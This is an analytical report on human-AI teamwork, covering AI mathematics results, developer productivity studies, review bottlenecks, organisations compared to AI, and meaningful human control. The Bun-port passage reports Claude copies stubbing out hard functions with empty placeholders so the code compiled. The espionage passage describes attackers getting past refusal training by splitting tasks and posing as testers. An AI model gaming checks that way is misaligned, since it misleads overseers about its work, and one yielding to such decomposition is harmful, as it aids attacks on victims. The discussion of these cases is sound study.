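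*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working alone, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test that mathematicians wrote for AI. In July 2025 the best score was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the test. People had chosen the problems and stated them precisely, so the score does not show whether the system could have found a worthwhile problem itself.

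On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). People no longer have to check the steps of the Lean proofs, but they still have to check that the formal statements match what the manuscripts claim. Mathematicians will also have to decide, without help from Lean, which of the 722 manuscripts are worth their attention.

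### AI research

AI research has no automatic checker like Lean. An experiment can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, or answer the right one unconvincingly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model had a similar outcome.

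In these two cases the machines could do the routine work but lacked the judgement of what made a convincing result. This is nearly the reverse of Licklider's complaint in 1957 that routine work took up most of his thinking time. However, two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be less generous in judging a different answer.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour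 tasks that the agents completed successfully.

This figure probably understates how much the agents depended on people, because it leaves out failed tasks. But an intervention could be anything from a one-line hint to a rescue, and the agents might have completed some of the tasks without one. OpenAI also made these measurements itself.

### Which contributions last?

Licklider guessed that the partnership between people and computers would last about 15 years. In chess, the corresponding period ran from 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, until at least 2009, when Riccio beat the 55 computers, and perhaps until 2017. In protein folding, people could still help software when it got stuck for about nine years after the Foldit result. Two fields are too few to predict how long the period will last in others, and AI now improves much faster than chess programs did.

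A clear score helped machines catch up in both fields. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results, and AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with known structures. Lean provides a similar check for proofs. If such scores are what matters, people will probably lose their remaining advantage in finding proofs before their advantage in choosing research questions, because there is no agreed way to score a question's worth.

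The lack of a score also makes it hard to know whether people are better at choosing questions. In 2005, Nickel's games against Hydra gave some evidence that a person could improve on the best machine. There is no comparable evidence that people choose better research problems than current AI does. People may choose the problems only because they own the computers and want the answers. The "human obsolescence" test of whether a system does as well alone as with people would require letting the AI choose the problems too and comparing the results several years later. Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from existing papers, and OpenAI's researchers set their own priorities, so neither group tested this.

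## How much faster does a team with machines work?

A machine may make a team faster even if it doesn't improve the quality of the team's work. The best evidence comes from software, where developers with AI write several times as much code but release only slightly more finished software. Much of the gap between code written and software released comes from steps people still do themselves, especially checking.

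### The part that does not speed up

Adding people speeds up only work that they can divide, such as the design of an airliner. A machine can also do its part faster, and an organisation can run more copies of it without recruiting or training anyone. Neither a faster machine nor more copies speeds up the steps that people keep for themselves.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a share s of a job stays as slow as before and the rest goes k times faster, Amdahl's law gives the gain for the whole job:

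speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and for 20 of those hours people must first decide what they want and later check the result, which can't overlap with the rest of the work. If machines do the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the whole job takes 28 hours, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines, the 20 hours of human work would remain, so the job could never go more than 5 times faster.

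If the machines also did half of the people's share, at the same tenfold speed, the job would take 19 hours and go 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines could not achieve that speedup with the original division of labour. Once the machines are fast, moving work from people to machines saves more time than making the machines faster.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Amdahl's law is about finishing one job sooner. A person can also get more done by starting other jobs while the machines work on the first. Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can supervise at once, and their simplest formula for it is:

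fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended / attention it then needs) + 1

If each agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise seven agents, a fan-out of 7. While one agent runs, the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of the other six. Amdahl's law gives the same limit, because 5 minutes of each agent's 35-minute cycle are human work, and 35 / 5 = 7.

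In practice seven is too many, because the formula assumes that the agents never need help at the same moment. In a standard queueing model, where both times vary exponentially with these averages, an average of 1.3 of the seven agents are waiting for attention, even though the supervisor is idle 19 per cent of the time. If the supervisor also needs two minutes at each switch to remember what the agent was doing, fan-out drops to about five.

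In OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, one person at a time supervised a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots in field exercises. Julie Adams and colleagues used body sensors to estimate the swarm commanders' workload. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions.

A commander chose a tactic for a whole group of robots and software worked out what each robot should do, so the commander made far fewer decisions than there were robots. If the commander had looked after 100 robots individually, each one would have had to run unattended for 99 times as long as it needed attention.

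The swarms also needed other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which had five human roles. An operator turned the mission plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the communications network and the condition of individual robots. The commander followed events without directly commanding the swarm, and two other roles covered work in the field. The ratio of "one person per hundred robots" therefore includes only the person giving the orders and leaves out the other labour the swarm required.

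### Trials with software developers

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the blog essay *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* points out that the developers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster. People's own reports of the time they save are therefore poor evidence.

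METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals are compatible with no effect. *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, rightly warns against quoting the 18 per cent as a proven gain.

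The true gain was probably larger, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it without AI. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a developer working by hand finishes a task in two hours, or four tasks in an eight-hour day. With four agents working in parallel, each task takes three hours, but the developer finishes almost 11 tasks a day. A trial that timed individual tasks would record a 50 per cent slowdown, even though the developer's output was 2.7 times as high.

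### Twice as many changes

Counting finished work avoids this problem. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling its engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

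By the end, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. But the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. Their preferred estimate is that, by April 2026, AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Averaged over the whole period, the estimates range from about 1.14 to 1.42 times, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

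He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on tool use and had many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was only about 12 per cent and not statistically significant. The developers in METR's first trial also worked on mature projects, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

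### From code to released software

A pull request is only a step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines the later steps with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

| Weekly output | With AI tools, compared with none |
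|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180 per cent, while releases rose by about 30 per cent. The figure for commits combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because the researchers could not measure their effect on releases.

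Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Two numbers describe a stage. If its input from the previous stage rises by 1 per cent, its output at first rises by θ per cent, and σ measures how easily more input can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of input multiplies the stage's output by only

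(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

With the values that best fitted the autocomplete data, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, output at the next stage would rise by at most 59 per cent if code became unlimited and people put the same effort into everything else. Repeating the calculation through all five later stages leaves a gain of only about 9 per cent in releases. The model is crude, but it shows how a large gain at the start of a process can almost disappear by the end. Agents probably do better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

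On these figures, each release contains roughly twice as many commits as before, so the missing releases are not all lost output. But users do not seem to have gained much. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps. The apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. If the second explanation is right, faster review alone would not remove the bottleneck.

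### One engineer and 64 agents

The speed-up can be much larger when a project needs little human work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude running at once, and after 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests.

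Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. In each workflow, one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. Sumner watched the results and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. At one point the copies were undoing one another's work. Later, some got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders.

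Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand. If so, the port was about 33 times faster in calendar time and 100 times faster in working time. Nobody tested that estimate, and he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The project suited machines unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, agents could translate different files at the same time, and the existing tests made more than a million checks. Like the proof checker in Tao's algebra project, the tests let people use work that no person had examined line by line. A team designing a new product has no old version to compare it with.

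The 11 days also did not include everything needed for a release. Sumner added the new code to the main project on 14 May, but on 8 July, 66 days after the start, the new version was still available only as a preview. In between, the team had worked through 11 rounds of automated security review and fixed 19 known errors that the port had introduced. Counting 66 days instead of 11 reduces the gain over Sumner's one-year estimate from 33-fold to less than sixfold. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a version written by hand would have needed testing too, and Anthropic had been using the new Bun in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this use by finding the names of 563 of the new source files inside Claude Code.

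### Review as the bottleneck

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped largely by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
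|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the earlier figures held in early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

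Pull requests written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, as one would expect if reviewers were the bottleneck. However, the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had found nothing important, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Reversals are a weak test, though, because they don't reflect unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

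Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related repositories. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The difference disappeared when the analysis took into account who contributed the changes. For heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the gap.

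Familiarity with a project may matter less than one would hope. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. AI-written code may take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations which found that AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no such difference.

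### Speed or attention

The average attention that people can give to each decision is

attention per decision = hours people spend checking / number of decisions

At He's company, if every reviewer spent as many hours on reviews as before, the average attention per pull request fell by about half (1.5 / 3.1 = 0.48). Output can keep growing faster than the time people spend checking it only if they give each change less attention. Finishing a single job much sooner can also require people to spend less time on it. In the 100-hour example, people spend 20 hours deciding and checking. To finish the job ten times faster, in 10 hours, they would have to cut those 20 hours by at least half, however fast the machines are.

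Sumner's project went much further, with the port adding about a million lines in 11 days. Reading them at one line per second without a break would have taken 280 hours, and 11 days is only 264 hours. He read a lot of the code himself, but had to rely on tests and AI reviewers for the rest.

People can use their attention better by checking the riskiest changes, or by making one decision for a whole group, as the swarm commanders did. But each further gain in speed leaves them less time per decision, which may weaken their control over the machines. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. A company could resist this pressure by hiring reviewers as fast as its output grows, but it would lose much of the saving that made the machines attractive.

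## Can outsiders predict and restrain a powerful organisation?

People outside an organisation can often tell what it is trying to achieve, but its individual decisions may still surprise them. They can restrain it through law, competition and public pressure, though in several well-known cases they did so only after people had died. Faster machines leave outsiders less time to react. They can also reduce the number of insiders who might refuse to take part or warn somebody.

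### Companies as "slow AI"

Some writers think companies and states have been superhuman agents with their own goals for centuries. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in Leipzig in December 2017, the science fiction writer Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead, as when carmakers lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross saw little evidence that human-like AI was coming soon and thought the history of companies was a better guide to the future.

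Chiang (2017), a science fiction writer, began *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* with a hypothetical AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its only task is to pick strawberries. Such an AI lacks insight, the ability to judge whether its course of action is a good idea. Chiang thought that corporations lack it too, because the market doesn't reward their managers for using the insight they have. He concluded that technologists had based their idea of superintelligence on their own companies, and that the power of those companies was the more urgent problem.

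Kuipers (2012) made a similar argument about firms, churches and governments in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. He considered the risk of a robot takeover very small, but feared that corporations might subjugate people without wiping them out, much as people keep dairy cows.

Writers on AI discussion forums compare companies to superintelligent AI and draw opposite conclusions. Some argue that every harmful company proves a system can be more capable than any person and still not care about people, even when most of the people in it do. Others reply that companies have made the world much richer with tolerable side effects, so a superintelligence might be manageable too.

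Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objected that a resemblance between companies and AI does not show that fears of AI are absurd. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist. The essay still agreed with part of Chiang's comparison. Facebook's employees all know that people value time with friends away from the screen, but the company has little incentive to act on this.

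The most useful part of the analogy seems to be that good intentions among an organisation's members don't guarantee good behaviour by the whole. The optimistic version of the analogy is weaker because it assumes that the restraints on companies would work equally well on something much faster and cleverer.

### Is an organisation really an agent?

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets this definition. List argues that firms and states do too, because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without attributing beliefs and goals to them. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not form an agent in this sense, and neither do workers on strike.

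On this view, a group agent is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. One large difference is that a company can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system can run without human involvement once somebody starts it.

People disagree about whether groups have real intentions, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the view that we only speak "as if" they do. For outsiders who want to predict or restrain a company, this dispute matters less than whether the company's behaviour depends on any one person. Kuipers points out that Apple removed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Anyone who had predicted Apple's future entirely from Jobs's plans would have gone wrong at that point.

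### Three judges

Even perfect knowledge of the members may not be enough to predict a group. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, used an example from legal theory in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) set out the votes:

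| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". The defendant loses if the court votes on the two questions separately and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability. An outsider who knew every judge's opinion would therefore still need to know the procedure to predict the verdict, and whoever chooses the procedure can determine the outcome.

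List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent views the members hold, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Real organisations avoid contradictions by giving up one of these conditions, for example by letting a chair decide.

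If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on p and q, a group of three contradicts itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. The figure approaches 25 per cent in very large groups. Colleagues in real organisations tend to agree with each other more than this, which makes contradictions rarer.

If liability requires three conditions and a court's three judges vote on each one separately, the court can reach a verdict that all three reject. Suppose each judge thinks a different condition fails. Each would find the defendant not liable, but every condition passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable.

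In some ways, organisations are easier to predict than people. List notes that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a selfish, rational agent better than any person does. Kuipers adds that boards and managers keep even a powerful individual from changing a company's priorities much. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that a ferry company will want its ships to leave on time, but much less confident about which safety proposals its managers will accept.

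### How far do Yudkowsky's objections hold?

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a company is a poor model of a superintelligence. They are also reasons to expect that outsiders can restrain a company, so we can test them against cases in which human organisations did serious harm.

Organising people into a company does not make them think faster. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares a company to sending a computer disk by post, which delivers a lot of data but takes a long time. He thinks companies are controllable largely because they are slow, so even governments can sometimes keep up with them. AISafety.info adds that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

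But slowness only gives outsiders time to act, and they may still lack a reason to. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without properly treating them. The study continued after penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The researchers published results in medical journals, so other doctors had decades to object.

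A company cannot redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI might be able to improve its own algorithms. Yudkowsky says that companies tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy when they try to improve how they think. This limits how clever they can become, but they can often bypass a member's judgement without changing it.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers disputed this. A senior Thiokol manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company recommended the launch, although the engineers had not changed their minds. The seals failed and seven astronauts died.

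Yudkowsky thinks companies are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee. Miles explains why with a model in which the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent and somebody always recognises the best one, the best of 100 ideas averages about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165, so ten times as many people improve the result by only a tenth. In practice, managers also reject ideas too unusual for them to recognise as good.

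However, an organisation with plenty of money and patience can do great harm with a simple strategy. In 2006 a US federal court found that the large cigarette companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking. They cast doubt on the evidence, which didn't require superhuman planning. Lawyers and historians could understand the strategy once they had the companies' internal documents, but they might not be able to understand a superintelligence's plan.

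Companies face competitors of similar strength, as well as governments, customers and suppliers. Stross says that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, largely because companies take one another over. This turnover prevents most companies from dominating permanently, but rivals don't always restrain one another's bad behaviour. In 1954 most of the big American cigarette makers published a joint advertisement questioning the evidence against smoking. None of them could gain much by exposing the others, because they all sold the same dangerous product.

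**Refusal and punishment.** Finally, Yudkowsky argues that a company consists of people who may refuse to cooperate and whom courts can punish individually. Executives who had a rival's boss murdered, for example, would risk prison while much of the profit went to shareholders.

Refusal and punishment both failed in the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. According to the official inquiry, the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

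| Case | Who objected beforehand? | What happened to the objection? | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry company, 1987 | Captains asked for lights to show whether the doors were shut | Managers brushed the idea aside | Manslaughter trial of the company and seven people collapsed |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | Their managers overruled them | No prosecutions |
| Tuskegee study, 1932–72 | A Public Health Service employee, from 1966 | Officials continued the study until he went to the press | No prosecutions; the government paid a settlement |

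The people who objected could not stop the work by refusing to take part. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the launch recommendation, so his superior signed it instead. On the ferry, the crew had no order to refuse, because nobody had told them to sail with the doors open.

The ferry trial collapsed because English law at the time required prosecutors to show that one sufficiently senior person was guilty of manslaughter, and nobody's individual failings were enough. List calls this a responsibility gap, because the blame the individuals deserve falls short of what one person would deserve for causing the same harm alone. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company of manslaughter for gross failures in how its senior managers organised its work.

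Punishing the company itself doesn't always work either. Kuipers notes that some firms treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business. If a firm cares only about money, a fine deters it only when

chance of punishment × fine > gain from the offence

If a firm would gain $10 million from breaking the law and has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. No fine would deter a firm with only $40 million to lose, but the prospect of prison might deter its managers.

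These cases were chosen because something went wrong, and disasters that employees quietly prevent are rarely recorded, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often refusal works. All three also involve harm to other people, so they don't contradict Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that directors and staff would balk at a plan that killed them too. An AI with no such personal stake would lack this reason to refuse.

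### Rules with gaps

Outsiders mostly restrain an organisation with rules they write in advance, such as laws, licences and contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such rules have gaps. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, and describing even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. A court may also not be able to check what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

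People usually manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker will walk around the vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think a list of human values would solve this, because the right action depends on circumstances. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, the worker may have to break the vase. They think an AI would need a way to consult the norms around it, as a person does.

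Rewarding what is easy to measure can make the gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics, in which teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can be better, even though it doesn't reward any particular result.

The same thing seems to have happened on the ferry. Managers pressed officers to leave Zeebrugge early, and anyone could check the departure time. But under the ship's orders, the captain was to assume that everything was ready unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody had to report that the doors were closed.

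A right to intervene can also be useless without information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's decision carried out. NASA's top officials had formal authority to stop the Challenger launch, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that they did not know about the engineers' warning. Regulators are often in a worse position, because they depend on the company they regulate for much of their information about it.

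### What machines change

Stross predicted that companies would keep each employee only as long as that person did the job better than software. This would remove people who can notice a gap in the rules, refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

Suppose a crime needs 50 participants, each of whom has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing and reporting it, and one report is enough to stop it. The crime goes ahead in only about 8 per cent of cases (0.95⁵⁰). If software does most of the work and the crime needs only five people, it goes ahead in about 77 per cent of cases (0.95⁵). These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators choose people who are unlikely to object, but a smaller group is still safer for them unless the software refuses to take part.

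In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it believed a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them.

People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, such as whether to start the next stage. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human team could have managed. It also sometimes presented public information as secret or reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

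Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work. The attackers got round this by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Splitting up work this way also keeps human employees from seeing the larger job they are part of, but employees can ask one another about it.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts it identified, and informed victims and the authorities. Anthropic could restrain the attackers because, as their supplier, it could see what they were doing and cut them off. The threat of punishment had not deterred them, and a government is unlikely to prosecute spies it sponsors.

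This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which sells the tool and markets itself on safety. Some security experts doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and complained that the company had published too few technical details for others to check its account. Even if the AI did less of the work than Anthropic reported, the attackers still depended on a company that could read their instructions.

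That dependence means an AI provider can have a log of every request the group makes, whereas conspirators who talk in person may leave no record. In this case, Anthropic used its own AI to analyse the large amount of data. Outsiders lose this advantage if a group runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because no provider then sees the requests.

To keep somebody answerable when software acts more independently, List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if somebody has agreed to take over liability for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, considers moral agency too onerous a requirement. He thinks the liability condition can work only by applying the principles that already justify holding groups responsible, so AI needs no special principles.

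*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp". Agents generally need resources to pursue their goals, and the paper argues that this need could give people leverage over their behaviour. A court might, for instance, fine an A-corp or freeze its assets. Such measures could work on a registered business that wants to keep trading, but they would do little against the espionage group, which hid its identity and could open new accounts under other names.

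## Does a person in the team keep the machine under control?

A person in a human-machine team can usually reject what the machine proposes or switch it off. But their control also depends on noticing when they should, and people often miss it. Doctors who first answered a question correctly have gone on to accept an AI's wrong answer, and in one large test, 86 per cent of the people supervising an AI agent approved a clearly dangerous command.

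### Why a person might make the team safer

A person brings aims to the team. If a doctor reads every diagnosis a program proposes, nobody has to write down in advance everything a good diagnosis should take into account. She can veto a bad one before it reaches the patient. A court can also hold her responsible afterwards, which gives her a reason to be careful.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building superhuman machines, because people would take part in it, but by the end of his 1993 essay he was no longer sure. He wrote that people have evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a mind designed from scratch might be more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

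Bostrom made a more specific case in *Superintelligence*. Nobody knows how to reliably give acceptable goals to a mind built from nothing, but an existing person's goals are already roughly acceptable before any enhancement. The weakness of enhancing a person is that those goals may not survive the process.

The argument is strongest when the person does most of the thinking. If software drafts a plan, carries it out and reports on the result, the person's good intentions affect only the parts she looks at. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to treating AI as a teammate because people who do so may stop supervising it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts the danger but thinks collaboration is fine as long as people keep the leading role and final authority. Giving people that authority formally is much easier than making sure they can use it.

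### When is control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. A soldier who fires whenever a computer prompts him to would not have such control. Governments broadly support the idea but have not agreed on a definition.

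The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain in detail:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** one can trace the system's behaviour and effects to at least one person who designs or uses it and properly understands it, both technically and morally.

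A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and doesn't respond to humidity. Similarly, a delivery robot that tracks the right reasons stops for a child in the road but not for a picture of one. Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot from moment to moment.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores video interviews on applicants' expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer appears to be in charge because it sets the pass mark, but it isn't told how the system calculates the scores. If the system marked people down for a regional accent, perhaps nobody would know. Tracing could then fail even if a manager approved every shortlist.

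They derive four requirements from the two conditions. Designers should set explicit limits on where the system may operate, based on what it ought to do as well as what it can do. People and AI need compatible pictures of the task and of each other. People should bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be linked to people who know they are responsible for them.

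These conditions require more than obedience. Software that does exactly what a gang of fraudsters wants would still fail the tracking condition, because the victims' reasons for not wanting to lose their money matter too.

### "Please stop the car!"

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

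| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

The passenger decides less with each type, from the first to the last. Yampolskiy thinks every choice has a serious drawback. People in control may give contradictory or malicious orders. A machine with better judgment may protect people, but it leaves them without control. He concludes that no arrangement can provide both control and safety.

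He also considers merging the person and the AI into one entity. At first the AI would add to the person's abilities. But as the AI improved and the brain did not, the brain would become a bottleneck. Eventually the brain would have nothing left to contribute, and the merged system would stop using it, openly or in effect.

Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. We can therefore infer little from his conclusion about an accountant using fraud-detection software. Slowing a process down is also not always a reason to remove a person from it. Judges slow down criminal trials considerably, but countries keep judges because they want more from a trial than speed.

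In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky also doubted that enhancing people was an easy solution. He argued that the brain did not evolve to be modified by its owner, and compared upgrading it to enlarging a bird to the size of a jumbo jet. A change that made someone far cleverer might also affect their loyalties or their sanity, and other people might notice before they did. This worry applies to changes in the brain itself, and not to a doctor who consults a chatbot, since she keeps the motives she had before.

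### The person left to watch

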